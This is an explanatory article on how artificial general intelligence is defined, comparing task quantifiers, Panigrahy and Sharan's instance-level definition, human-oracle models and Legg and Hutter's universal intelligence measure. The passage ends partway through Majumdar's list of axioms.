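# Defining artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding humans on every task

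## What the claim says and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a system built for one job such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced it around 2002. Several companies now say they aim to build AGI. A common short description is that an AGI always matches or exceeds human capability. Whether any system fits that description depends on what "always", "human" and "capability" mean, and people who define AGI interpret those words differently.

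Definitions of AGI differ most plainly in how many tasks the system has to manage. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), compare several definitions, including one that Ryan Greenblatt introduced for forecasting, which covers "virtually all cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's short briefing *AGI*, requires "most economically valuable work". A system that falls short of people on three tasks out of a thousand fails the "every" test, passes the "most" test, and probably passes the "virtually all" test, though nobody has said how many exceptions "virtually" allows. *Defining AI Agents* (2026),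 a compendium of criteria for grading AI systems, puts mastery of most human cognitive task domains and mastery of all of them on separate levels.

Small changes in wording can change people's answers considerably. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents the "every task" question and asked 774 when all occupations would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is arguably a bundle of tasks. The researchers could not explain the gap. It may be a framing effect, but the questions also had different lead-ins. Only respondents to the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations question followed questions about particular jobs. For a definition, the 69-year gap matters more than the dates themselves, which are now three years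 old.

Researchers have also used the same label for different milestones. Grace and colleagues called their "every task" milestone high-level machine intelligence. In an older survey, first published in 2016 and reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the same name for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap using Müller and Bostrom's wording, though the respondents had answered the stricter question.

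The phrase "always matching or exceeding human capability" comes from the computer scientists Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California, who used it to define AGI in a paper posted in September 2025. In the revised version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) keep the phrase but call the property human-level reasoning. They still relate it to AGI, while remarking that AGI has no well-accepted definition. The new name is safer because a theorem about systems that always match humans at certain reasoning problems does not by itself apply to a system that does most paid work.

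### A template

All these wordings are ways of filling in one sentence:

For Q tasks t in T, P(A, t, B) ≥ P(H, t, B′).

A is the system, and H is the human or humans it is compared with. T is the range of tasks, P is the measure of performance, and B and B′ are the budgets of time, computation, money and tools for the system and the human, respectively. Q is the quantifier, which can be "every", "most" or "on average". ≥ means "matches or exceeds", and a definition that uses "outperform" or "better" needs a strict > instead.

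"On average" needs a slightly different form, because it compares two totals and not two scores task by task:

Σ p(t) P(A, t, B) ≥ Σ p(t) P(H, t, B′).

Here p(t) is the weight of task t, and the weights form a task distribution. "Better on average" has no definite meaning without a task distribution.

Definitions of AGI often differ mainly in which tasks they cover. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines AGI as equalling or surpassing human performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", meaning activities such as analysing data, writing and programming, but not physical tasks. A system that cannot wire a house could meet that definition. It could not meet the wording of Grace and colleagues, which has no such limit, and their questionnaire lists wiring a new home among its milestones. They do tell respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human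 is the advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. A definition that covers every task can hardly avoid some exemption of this kind, because otherwise every machine would fail for a reason unrelated to ability.

Definitions differ on which humans the system must match. Müller and Bostrom chose a typical human, Greenblatt chose the best human professionals, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers only to "human performance". The choice can make the test trivial or very hard. A typical person cannot translate a contract from Hungarian or land an aeroplane, so a system that matches a typical person on specialised tasks may have almost no skill at them. No single human meets the standard of matching the best professional in each field.

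Performance could mean how often a system succeeds, how good its results are, how fast it works or how much it costs. Grace and colleagues require machines to do tasks "better and more cheaply", so a machine that did flawless work at ten times a worker's wage would not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan set a low bar for reliability and count a problem as within a system's reach if the system solves it with any probability above zero.

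The time and other resources allowed for each task get the least attention. With one minute each, a person and a machine can be compared on trivia and mental arithmetic, but hardly on running a laboratory. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties capabilities to performance "in specific conditions", but its entry for AGI names no conditions. METR, for its own purposes, reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert. It counts projects lasting months as part of that work, which implies that the human gets months to do them.

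"Every" is the only quantifier under which failing a single task disqualifies a system. "Most" sounds less demanding but is harder to define, and Sarma and colleagues complain that OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. It could mean most of the tasks by number, by the hours people spend on them or by the wages they earn. A system could master ninety tasks out of a hundred while the other ten take up more than half of all working hours.

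### A worked example

Suppose the task range contains only four tasks, and there are two humans, Ann and Bo. Performance is the share of attempts that succeed, and everyone has the same budget.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bo | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5875 |
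| Better of the two | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.775 |
| System | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

With equal weights, the system averages 0.85, well ahead of Ann at 0.6 and Bo at 0.575. It also beats the 0.775 average of an imaginary person with the better of Ann's and Bo's skill on each task. If we compare the system with the average human on each task, it passes even the "every task" test, but only just, because it ties at 0.7 on task 3.

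The system fails that test against actual people, because Ann does better on task 3 and Bo does better on task 2. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task in the range, so the system dominates neither of them. Requiring only "most tasks" gives a third pattern. The system matches or beats Ann on three of the four tasks, and Bo on three of the four, but it matches or beats whichever of them is better at the task on only two, which is not a majority.

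These verdicts describe the same, unchanged system. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the system "matches humans".

The ranking by average also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If task 3 gets 85% of the weight and each of the others gets 5%, Ann comes out ahead, 0.76 to 0.73. The "every" verdict does not depend on weights, but it does depend on how the work is divided into tasks. If tasks 2 and 3 are merged into one, with half the attempts drawn from each, Ann scores 0.5 on it, Bo 0.75 and the system 0.775. The system then does at least as well as both people on all three tasks. Merging tasks can hide a failure on one of them, so how demanding "every task" is depends on the list.

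### Instances and tasks

The finest comparison is on single problems, or instances. An instance might be one chess position or one program to check for errors, while a task is a family of instances of one kind, such as chess or program verification. The table gives success rates for whole tasks, so it doesn't show which instances each party solves. Suppose task 1 consists of twenty problems, of which Ann solves eighteen and the system nineteen. The system exceeds Ann on the task, but if she solves the one problem it misses, it doesn't match her on that instance. A system that solves every instance Ann solves, though, must have at least her success rate on the task, however the instances are weighted.

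Chess engines show this gap in practice. They have long beaten the strongest human players over whole games, yet Panigrahy and Sharan write that many advanced engines still struggle to evaluate certain positions that human experts find relatively easy. They think this is probably because the engines work in a narrow way. Such an engine is superhuman if chess counts as one task, but if each position is a separate test, any of these positions is a counterexample, an instance in the task range that the comparator solves and the system does not. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition applies to instances, which makes it much stricter than its informal wording suggests.

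### The order of the quantifiers

Changing the order of "every" and "there is" can change what a sentence means. In the table, Bo beats the system on task 2 and Ann beats it on task 3, so for each of these tasks there is a person who beats the system. It does not follow that there is a person who beats it on both, and in the table no one does. The first claim allows a different person for each task, while the second requires the same person for both.

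Claims about what machines cannot do need the same care. "For every system there is an instance that it fails" means that each system fails on some problem, which may differ between systems. "There is an instance that every system fails" is a much stronger claim, because it means that a single problem defeats them all. In casual talk, "there is an instance for every system" could mean either. Most of the famous impossibility results in computing are of the first, weaker kind.

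The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops or runs for ever on a given input. Many instances are easy, such as a program that only prints one line or one that only repeats an empty loop. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm gets every instance right. The proof starts by assuming that a perfect checker exists, one that always finishes and always answers "halts" or "runs for ever" correctly. A programmer could then use the checker to build a second program, called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses the checker to predict what that program does when its input is its own text, and then does the opposite. It loops for ever if the checker returns "halts" and stops if the checker returns "runs for ever". When Contrary is run on its own text, its behaviour makes either answer false, so the perfect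 checker cannot exist. A yes-or-no question that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case is called undecidable.

A real checker can avoid giving a false answer here by answering "don't know" or by never finishing, but neither counts as solving the instance. The proof also needs an unlimited supply of programs, because for any finite list of instances some algorithm gives all the right answers. That algorithm could simply look them up in a table, though nobody may know how to fill in the table.

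Turing showed that every checker fails on some instance. He did not show that one instance defeats every checker, and none does, because any particular program on a particular input either halts or does not. A checker that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs for ever" must therefore be right about that instance, though neither is useful in general. Panigrahy and Sharan, whose argument is built on a similar self-referring construction, discuss an apparent remedy, which is to train a successor, A′, to solve the instance that defeats system A. A′ would solve that instance, but the same construction applied to A′ yields a new instance that A′ cannot solve.

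Turing's theorem concerns only algorithms, and it does not by itself show that machines fall short of people. People have no general method for the halting problem either. To refute the claim that a system "matches humans on every instance," someone has to show that a human can solve a particular instance that the system cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan argue that such a human exists whenever the system never answers falsely and people assume that it never does.

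## The view that a system must solve every instance a human can prove

Panigrahy and Sharan call a system a human-level reasoning system if it can solve every instance that some human can solve with a proof. The system does not have to solve the instance every time, only with a probability above zero. In symbols:

For every x in X: if some person h has a provably correct solution to x, then Pr[A solves x] > 0.

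X is the set of instances, A is the system, and the probability is over A's own random choices. Suppose X has four instances. Ann can prove the answers to the first and second, Bo can prove those to the second and third, and nobody can prove the answer to the fourth. The system must solve the first three. A system that solves only the first, second and fourth fails, even though it solves more instances than either Ann or Bo.

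### Why the definition has this form

Because the definition judges single instances, its verdict doesn't depend on how anyone groups them into tasks.

"A human" means anyone, and it can be a different person for each instance. The system must therefore match everyone's proofs combined, which no single person could do.

Panigrahy and Sharan count a person as having a provably correct solution only if the person can provide a proof, and they supply a proof whenever they say that people can solve a problem. This rules out lucky guesses and leaves little room for dispute about whether the person succeeded. The system only has to give the right answer. This easier standard suits a paper about what systems cannot do, because a system that fails it would also fail any harder one.

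The "if" excludes every instance that no human can solve. A system's performance on these instances doesn't affect whether it passes, so the "exceeding" in "matching or exceeding human capability" plays no part in the formal test. If "has a solution" refers to what people can prove today, the set of instances that count can also grow, and an unchanged system could pass one year and fail the next. For example, a system that couldn't settle Fermat's Last Theorem could have passed before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but not afterward.

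The definition is slightly inconsistent about how hard the human's proof may be. The main condition covers any instance with a human proof, but when Panigrahy and Sharan restate what it takes to fail, they mention an instance that a human can "easily and provably" solve. A system that missed only theorems with 200-page proofs would fail the main condition but would not clearly fail the restated one. Panigrahy and Sharan's results don't depend on this difference, because their counterexamples have short proofs.

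### The case for the definition

Panigrahy and Sharan start from the common view that a system with human-level reasoning on a task should be at least as capable as a human on that task. They compare their definition with two accounts of superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The top level of a 2024 scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues is a system "outperforming 100% of humans" on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition requires a system to do at least as well as humans on every instance, but not to outperform them.

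Neither standard implies the other. A system could outperform everyone overall and still miss an instance that a person can prove, as a chess engine can. Another system could solve every instance people can prove without outperforming the best person at anything.

Panigrahy and Sharan illustrate this mainly with chess. Suppose a system claimed to be human-level is good at chess but struggles with positions where most players can find and prove the solution without much difficulty. They argue that such a system lacks some aspect of human cognition, and so is arguably not human-level.

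A well-known type of position that chess engines misjudge is the fortress, in which the weaker side sets up a barrier that the stronger side can't break through. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that in an April 2025 game between two leading engines, Stockfish rated a position as practically a certain win for White, although Black had a fortress that humans can readily see. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

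In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues measured the weakness in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They collected 53 difficult puzzles, including fortresses, to test how accurately it judged positions. A quickly trained version solved 3.64% of them, even with a million simulated lines of play per position. The researchers write that humans can solve most puzzles of this kind, but they cite a chess news article for this and did not test people on the same set.

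Training largely fixed the weakness. When the researchers let AlphaZero start its practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, its score rose to 96.23%. When it practised on some of the puzzles and was tested on the rest, it scored 88.24%. It scored only 11.76% when it practised on one kind of Penrose position, a type of puzzle built to confuse computers, and was tested on another. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in these puzzles. The difficulty lies in generalising to unfamiliar positions and in exploring enough lines of play. Engines have also improved since, and the release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026) describe it as significantly better at evaluating fortresses than earlier versions.

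A chess engine can misjudge who is winning in a position and still avoid losing from it, so whether it fails an instance can depend on the task. The Penrose Institute published a position in which White has only a king and four pawns, and said an average player should be able to see that a draw is possible, according to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* points out that engines rate White as losing there but easily hold the draw when they play it out. The same article gives a second position in which White can draw only by sacrificing a bishop and then locking the board with pawns. Engines choose another move and lose.

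These gaps matter little for winning games. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* makes this point about Stockfish, which beats people anyway. McShane describes an engine that beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in fast online games after starting each one a knight down. The gaps matter more to someone who needs the right answer about one particular position. Program verification is often like that, because the user has one program to check and gains little from the checker's record on others.

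The analogy supports a weaker definition than the one Panigrahy and Sharan adopt, because it concerns positions that *most* players can solve without much difficulty, while their definition counts anything that even one person can prove. It is far less obvious that a system falls short of human-level reasoning because it misses something that only one specialist in the world can do.

The formal definition also differs from chess in setting no time limit. Chess is finite, so a program with unlimited time and memory could work out every position by exhaustive search. Real engines fail because they have to stop long before finishing that search, but under the definition an engine could search for longer than the age of the universe and still pass.

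### Two simple systems that test the definition

Neither of the following examples comes from Panigrahy and Sharan's paper, but both follow from their definition.

The first is a random guesser. A system that picks at random among k possible answers is right with probability 1/k, which is above zero. For the question "does this program always halt?", a coin flip has a 50% chance of being right about any given program, including any that a human can prove something about. Under a literal reading of the definition, the coin is therefore a human-level reasoning system for program verification.

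Guessing works even when there are infinitely many possible answers, provided each can be written as a finite string of bits. The system flips a coin until it lands tails, counts the flips, n, and answers with n random bits. Any particular n-bit answer comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 4⁻ⁿ. For a 100-bit answer, that is about 6 in 10⁶¹, which is tiny but above zero.

Accuracy is a separate requirement that a system never give a false answer, though it may abstain. This rules out a system that guesses by flipping a coin, which is wrong about half the time. A system that always abstains is perfectly accurate, but it fails the definition if a human can prove even one instance.

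The low bar of "above zero" makes much more sense for an accurate system. Suppose such a system solves an instance 1% of the time and abstains otherwise. If its runs are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 runs produces an answer is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the user knows that any answer is correct. Flipping the coin 500 times gives about 250 votes for each side, so the user can't tell which is right.

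The second system is a proof searcher. It uses a fixed theory, meaning a list of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check mechanically. The theory must also be sound, so that everything it proves is true. Given a program to verify, the searcher works like this:

1. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first.
2. It checks whether each string is a valid proof that the program always halts, or a valid proof that it doesn't.
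3. It gives the corresponding answer as soon as it finds a proof, and keeps searching until then.

The searcher is accurate because the theory is sound, and if no proof exists it runs for ever without answering. Any proof a human has in the theory is a finite string, so the searcher eventually reaches it. It therefore solves with certainty every instance that humans can prove in that theory. The random guesser can also be made accurate by adding a proof checker. The program then writes down one random string, answers if the string is a valid proof, and otherwise abstains. It always stops and has some chance of solving each of those instances.

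A system can be accurate and still match humans as long as human proofs stay inside one fixed, sound theory. But people may go beyond that theory by using their belief that it is sound as a premise, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency. Panigrahy and Sharan's incompatibility theorem relies on a premise of this kind, since it lets people assume that the system is accurate. Whether the proof searcher meets their definition depends on which premises a human proof may use, and they don't specify these.

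The searcher is also too slow to be practical. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ strings of up to 1,000 bits, and 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of ordinary text. Cleverer methods help, but some are still very slow to prove facts that people find easy, such as the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Large classes of algorithms need exponential time to prove it, as Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), meaning that the work multiplies with each step up in the size of the problem. Such an algorithm could pass Panigrahy and Sharan's test and still be useless beyond small cases.

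### What the definition leaves out

Much of what people do has no provable answer. Nobody can prove that a translation reads well, that a diagnosis is right or that a lesson suited the class. A system that always abstains meets the condition on such tasks, so the definition doesn't test whether a system can do most paid work, or most of what the broader definitions of AGI cover. Panigrahy and Sharan restrict their main results to three mathematical tasks: program verification, planning a sequence of moves to reach a goal, and determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another.

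The general definition also sets no limit on time or energy. A system that took a thousand years and a power station's output to check a ten-line program would match a student who did it in an hour. Panigrahy and Sharan do consider running time in a separate result on the network problem, where they show that certain systems need almost as many steps as the network has points, even though a short proof settles the answer.

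Under this definition, a success rate of one in a trillion counts as much as certainty. Requiring a success rate of at least two-thirds on every instance would rule out a system that answers by flipping a coin. But it would also make the definition harder to meet, so a proof that no system of a given kind meets it would show less.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system that fails the definition could still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also accept that human reasoning is limited and prone to error, and they don't claim that people reason better overall.

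### An earlier approach: the human as an oracle

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, instead proposed a model of computation that "includes a human in the process". A program can send questions to a person and use the replies. The person serves as an oracle, the computer science term for an imaginary device that answers questions of some kind on demand. The aim was to relate the basic problems of AI to one another, according to *Eyal Amir*, a University of Illinois profile of one of the two researchers. Amir thought that solving such problems in isolation missed the underlying computational issue.

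Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, sets out the model in symbols. In its simplest form, the human is a set of languages:

H ⊆ {L | L ⊆ Σ*}.

Σ* is the set of all finite strings, and a language L is the set of strings for which the answer to some yes-or-no question is "yes". For example, the set of all image files that show a cat is a language. H contains the languages that a person can decide, and the simplest version assumes that the person always answers correctly and takes the same time whatever the input. Other versions attach a number or function to each language, such as the time the person needs for an input of a given length, the probability that the answer is right, or a measure of reward, because people do better on some tasks when someone pays them. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition leaves out time, reliability and payment.

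The work needed to solve a problem is then a pair ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, with the human's share first and the machine's second. For reading printed text the pair is ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩. O(1) means that the human's share stays below a fixed limit however long the text is, and poly(n) means that the machine's share grows no faster than some power of the length n. On this approach, a machine has caught up with people on a problem when it no longer needs the human's share and its own share is still feasible. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) later used a similar model to compare real systems that assign steps to people.

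The oracle model can cover tasks such as recognising a face, which people do well but can't prove they have done correctly. However, it has to take human ability as given, whereas in Panigrahy and Sharan's approach, anyone who doubts that a human solved an instance can check the proof.

Shahaf and Amir's title refers to "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo is credited with coining in the 1980s for problems so hard that solving one would require human-level intelligence. Yampolskiy formally defines a problem as AI-complete if a human oracle can solve it and a reasonably fast program (one that runs in polynomial time) can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. His oracle can be either the union of all human minds, which he calls HumanBest, or their average answer. Panigrahy and Sharan use a standard close to HumanBest but add proof as a condition.

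An AI-complete problem would be very useful for testing whether a system matches humans on everything. A system that fully solved it could solve every problem the human oracle can, so one test could replace an endless list. Yampolskiy's first example is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He argues that an examiner can turn any problem people can solve into a question in the test. This is true, but only because the test allows questions about anything. Passing in this sense still requires answering every possible question as well as a human would. He argues that chess is not AI-complete because a board can hold only a limited amount of information.

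In April 2007 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *AI-completeness* that nobody had yet proved anything to be AI-complete. His candidate was the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. McCarthy noted that this problem is undecidable. A program that searches for proofs will eventually confirm every valid sentence, but it may run forever on a sentence that is not valid. According to *AI-complete*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, people still mostly use "AI-complete" informally to say that a problem is very hard.

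Luis von Ahn and colleagues proposed another formula in 2003, for use in computer security. As Yampolskiy quotes it, an AI problem consists of a set of instances S, a probability distribution D over them and a function f that gives the right answers. Some fraction of humans must answer correctly with probability above δ on an instance drawn from D. A program solves the problem if its success rate is at least δ within a time limit τ. An instance that comes up once in a billion draws barely affects that rate, but a program that can never find its answer fails Panigrahy and Sharan's test if a human can prove it.

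## The view that generality is an average over a stated range of tasks

Von Ahn's formula averages a program's success over a stated distribution of problems. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) apply the same idea to the widest range of tasks they could justify. Their score averages an agent's performance over essentially every task a computer could set.

### Universal intelligence

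Legg and Hutter start from the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward differs between environments. Each environment therefore includes its own goal and corresponds to a task in other definitions.

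In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. To keep scores comparable, they require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while a player who always guesses two heads averages 0.25.

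An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of such values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) V(π, e).

Here π is the agent, e is an environment and V(π, e) is the total reward the agent can expect in e. The sum runs over all computable environments that meet the limit on reward. "Computable" means a program can calculate the probability of each thing the environment might do next, so games of chance are included.

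K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program (a universal Turing machine). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits about one in a billion. Failing completely in the 30-bit environment lowers an agent's score by about as much as losing a millionth of the reward available in the 10-bit one.

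There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is the best. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for making the simpler guess.

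*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who accepts it could object to the weights, because Occam's razor is advice about what to expect when the evidence is inconclusive, not about which tasks matter. Diagnosing patients or running a school would take a very long program to describe, so these tasks get almost no weight.

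The formula gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats them. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

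AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Because no program can compute K in general, no real machine can be AIXI, and nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say the measure is "only asymptotically computable" and that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

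### Why there is no human in the formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that was "in no way anthropocentric". An IQ score compares a person with a larger group. They thought this kind of comparison would work badly for machines, because some might be many orders of magnitude better than others and the group would keep changing as technology advanced, so they chose an absolute scale.

The obvious way to make humans the benchmark again is to ask whether Υ(system) ≥ Υ(human). But Legg and Hutter had no human score, and they suspected that it might not be very high. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. If not, a system could pass this test for "human level" and still be unable to do most of what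 people do.

The formula also does not limit computation. Legg and Hutter argue that efficiency is not part of intelligence, and they would accept as intelligent an agent that looked up its answers in an impossibly large table, provided it performed well. Their definition resembles Panigrahy and Sharan's in this respect.

Researchers still use the theory. Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a continuum of machine intelligence that passes through human-level AGI and ends at "Universal AI". The paper characterises AGI informally and gives no score at which it begins.

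### How the score depends on the reference machine

A description that is short on one reference machine can be long on another. The difference is at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can make one machine imitate the other. But *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) points out that this number is as large as the imitation program. If the program takes 100 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

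*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. The paper discounts later rewards and allows a slightly larger class of environments, but its score has the same form. Its argument can be illustrated with an AIXI that is built on an ordinary reference machine and whose first action is "left". A different machine can put 99% of the weight on a single environment, where an agent that starts with "left" never gets any reward again and an agent that starts with anything else gets the maximum forever. All the other environments share the remaining 1%. Every environment still has some weight, so the new scale is as legitimate as the old one under the theory's rules. On the new scale, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

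They also prove that for any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program can follow, there is a machine that gives the policy a score as close as you like to the best possible, even if the policy is to do nothing. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no further reward after the first departure from it. If this environment has enough weight, the best plan is to follow the policy, unless the expected reward for doing so is close to zero.

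An AIXI built on such a machine also follows the policy set for it. In Leike and Hutter's example, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI copies the policy and does worse than random guessing. An AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score almost as low as any agent can when it is measured on an ordinary machine.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that each machine can imitate the other with a short program doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the threat works whenever the agent can expect more than 1% of the maximum reward from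 obeying. By Leike and Hutter's count, the rigged machine then needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The requirement also means choosing a machine as the standard, which is the same choice as before.

Averaging over all reference machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies the related problem of predicting sequences, where a poor choice of machine can also make the guarantees on prediction error arbitrarily weak. It proves that a weighted mixture of the standard priors, one for each machine, is itself a prior of the same kind, and someone still has to choose the weights.

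Universal intelligence is still meaningful, because every agent has a definite score once people agree on a reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* suggests using a large language model, which would settle the choice by convention. But "more intelligent" would then mean "more intelligent on this scale", and a different convention could reverse the ranking of two agents.

### "Better in most environments" without weights

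A comparison could avoid weights by requiring the better agent to do at least as well as the other in every computable environment, but Leike and Hutter prove that no agent would then count as strictly better than any other. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, looks for a weaker standard that still needs no numerical weights. He treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there, or for a tie.

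Simple majority voting can go in circles, as with these rewards:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B in two environments out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. To prevent this, Alexander replaces "majority" with an ultrafilter, which is a way of deciding which sets of environments count as "most". It has to follow four rules:

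1. The empty set doesn't count as most.
2. If a set counts as most, so does any larger set that contains it.
3. If two sets count as most, so does their overlap.
4. For any set, either it counts as most or the set of all the other environments does.

A is then more intelligent than B if A earns more reward in most environments. Alexander proves that for any two agents, exactly one of these is true: A is more intelligent, B is more intelligent, or they tie. He also proves that if A is more intelligent than B and B is more intelligent than C, then A is more intelligent than C. A beats C wherever the environments in which A beats B overlap with those in which B beats C, and by rule 3 that overlap also counts as most. Rule 3 fails if "most" means a majority. In the table, environments 1 and 3 are a majority and so are environments 1 and 2, but they overlap only in environment 1, which is not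 a majority.

With a finite number of environments, the rules imply that a single environment determines every comparison. Alexander rejects that because no single environment is a good test. For any agent, another agent could earn the same reward there by replaying the same list of actions and ignoring everything it observes. With infinitely many environments, there are ultrafilters for which no single environment determines the result, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can write one down explicitly.

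Under the four rules, these ultrafilters never count a finite set of environments as most, so changing the test results in a million environments would never change the verdict. By contrast, Alexander complains that Legg and Hutter's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although almost all environments are more complex. The exact cut-off depends on the reference machine, but there must be one because the weights have a finite total, so some finite set of environments carries 99% of it.

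The method also gives no credit for breadth. Suppose A does well in even-numbered environments and earns nothing in odd-numbered ones, while B does the reverse. A combined agent that acts like A in even-numbered environments and like B in odd-numbered ones does well everywhere. But the ultrafilter treats either the even or the odd environments as the majority. If the even ones are the majority, the combined agent only ties with A. Alexander proves that every combination of this kind ties with one of its two members.

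The comparison ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. The comparison also depends on the list of environments and on the ultrafilter, and Alexander suggests that different choices might measure different types of intelligence. He says his comparisons are purely theoretical and not really appropriate for human beings. Their main advantage is that theorems about them are easier to prove, so *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses them instead of Legg and Hutter's score.

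### Majumdar's indexed definition

Legg and Hutter tried to find one range of tasks and one weighting for everybody. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no such choice exists and that every claim about AGI has to state its own. He writes the claim as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B).

These are the parts of the earlier template without the human, with μ for the task distribution and Π for the measure of performance.

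A system has to satisfy nine axioms to count as an AGI. The most important for a claim about "every task" is breadth:

Pr[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ.

The axiom requires the system to reach a performance of at least θ on all but a share δ of the tasks, as weighted by μ. With θ = 0.8, δ = 5% and equal weights, the system in the earlier table fails because it scores only 0.7 on task 3, which has 25% of the weight. If task 3 had only 4% of the weight, the same system would pass.

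The other eight axioms cover different abilities:

- **Adaptivity:** the system becomes competent at a new task after limited practice.
- **Transfer:** experience with some tasks raises its average performance on others.
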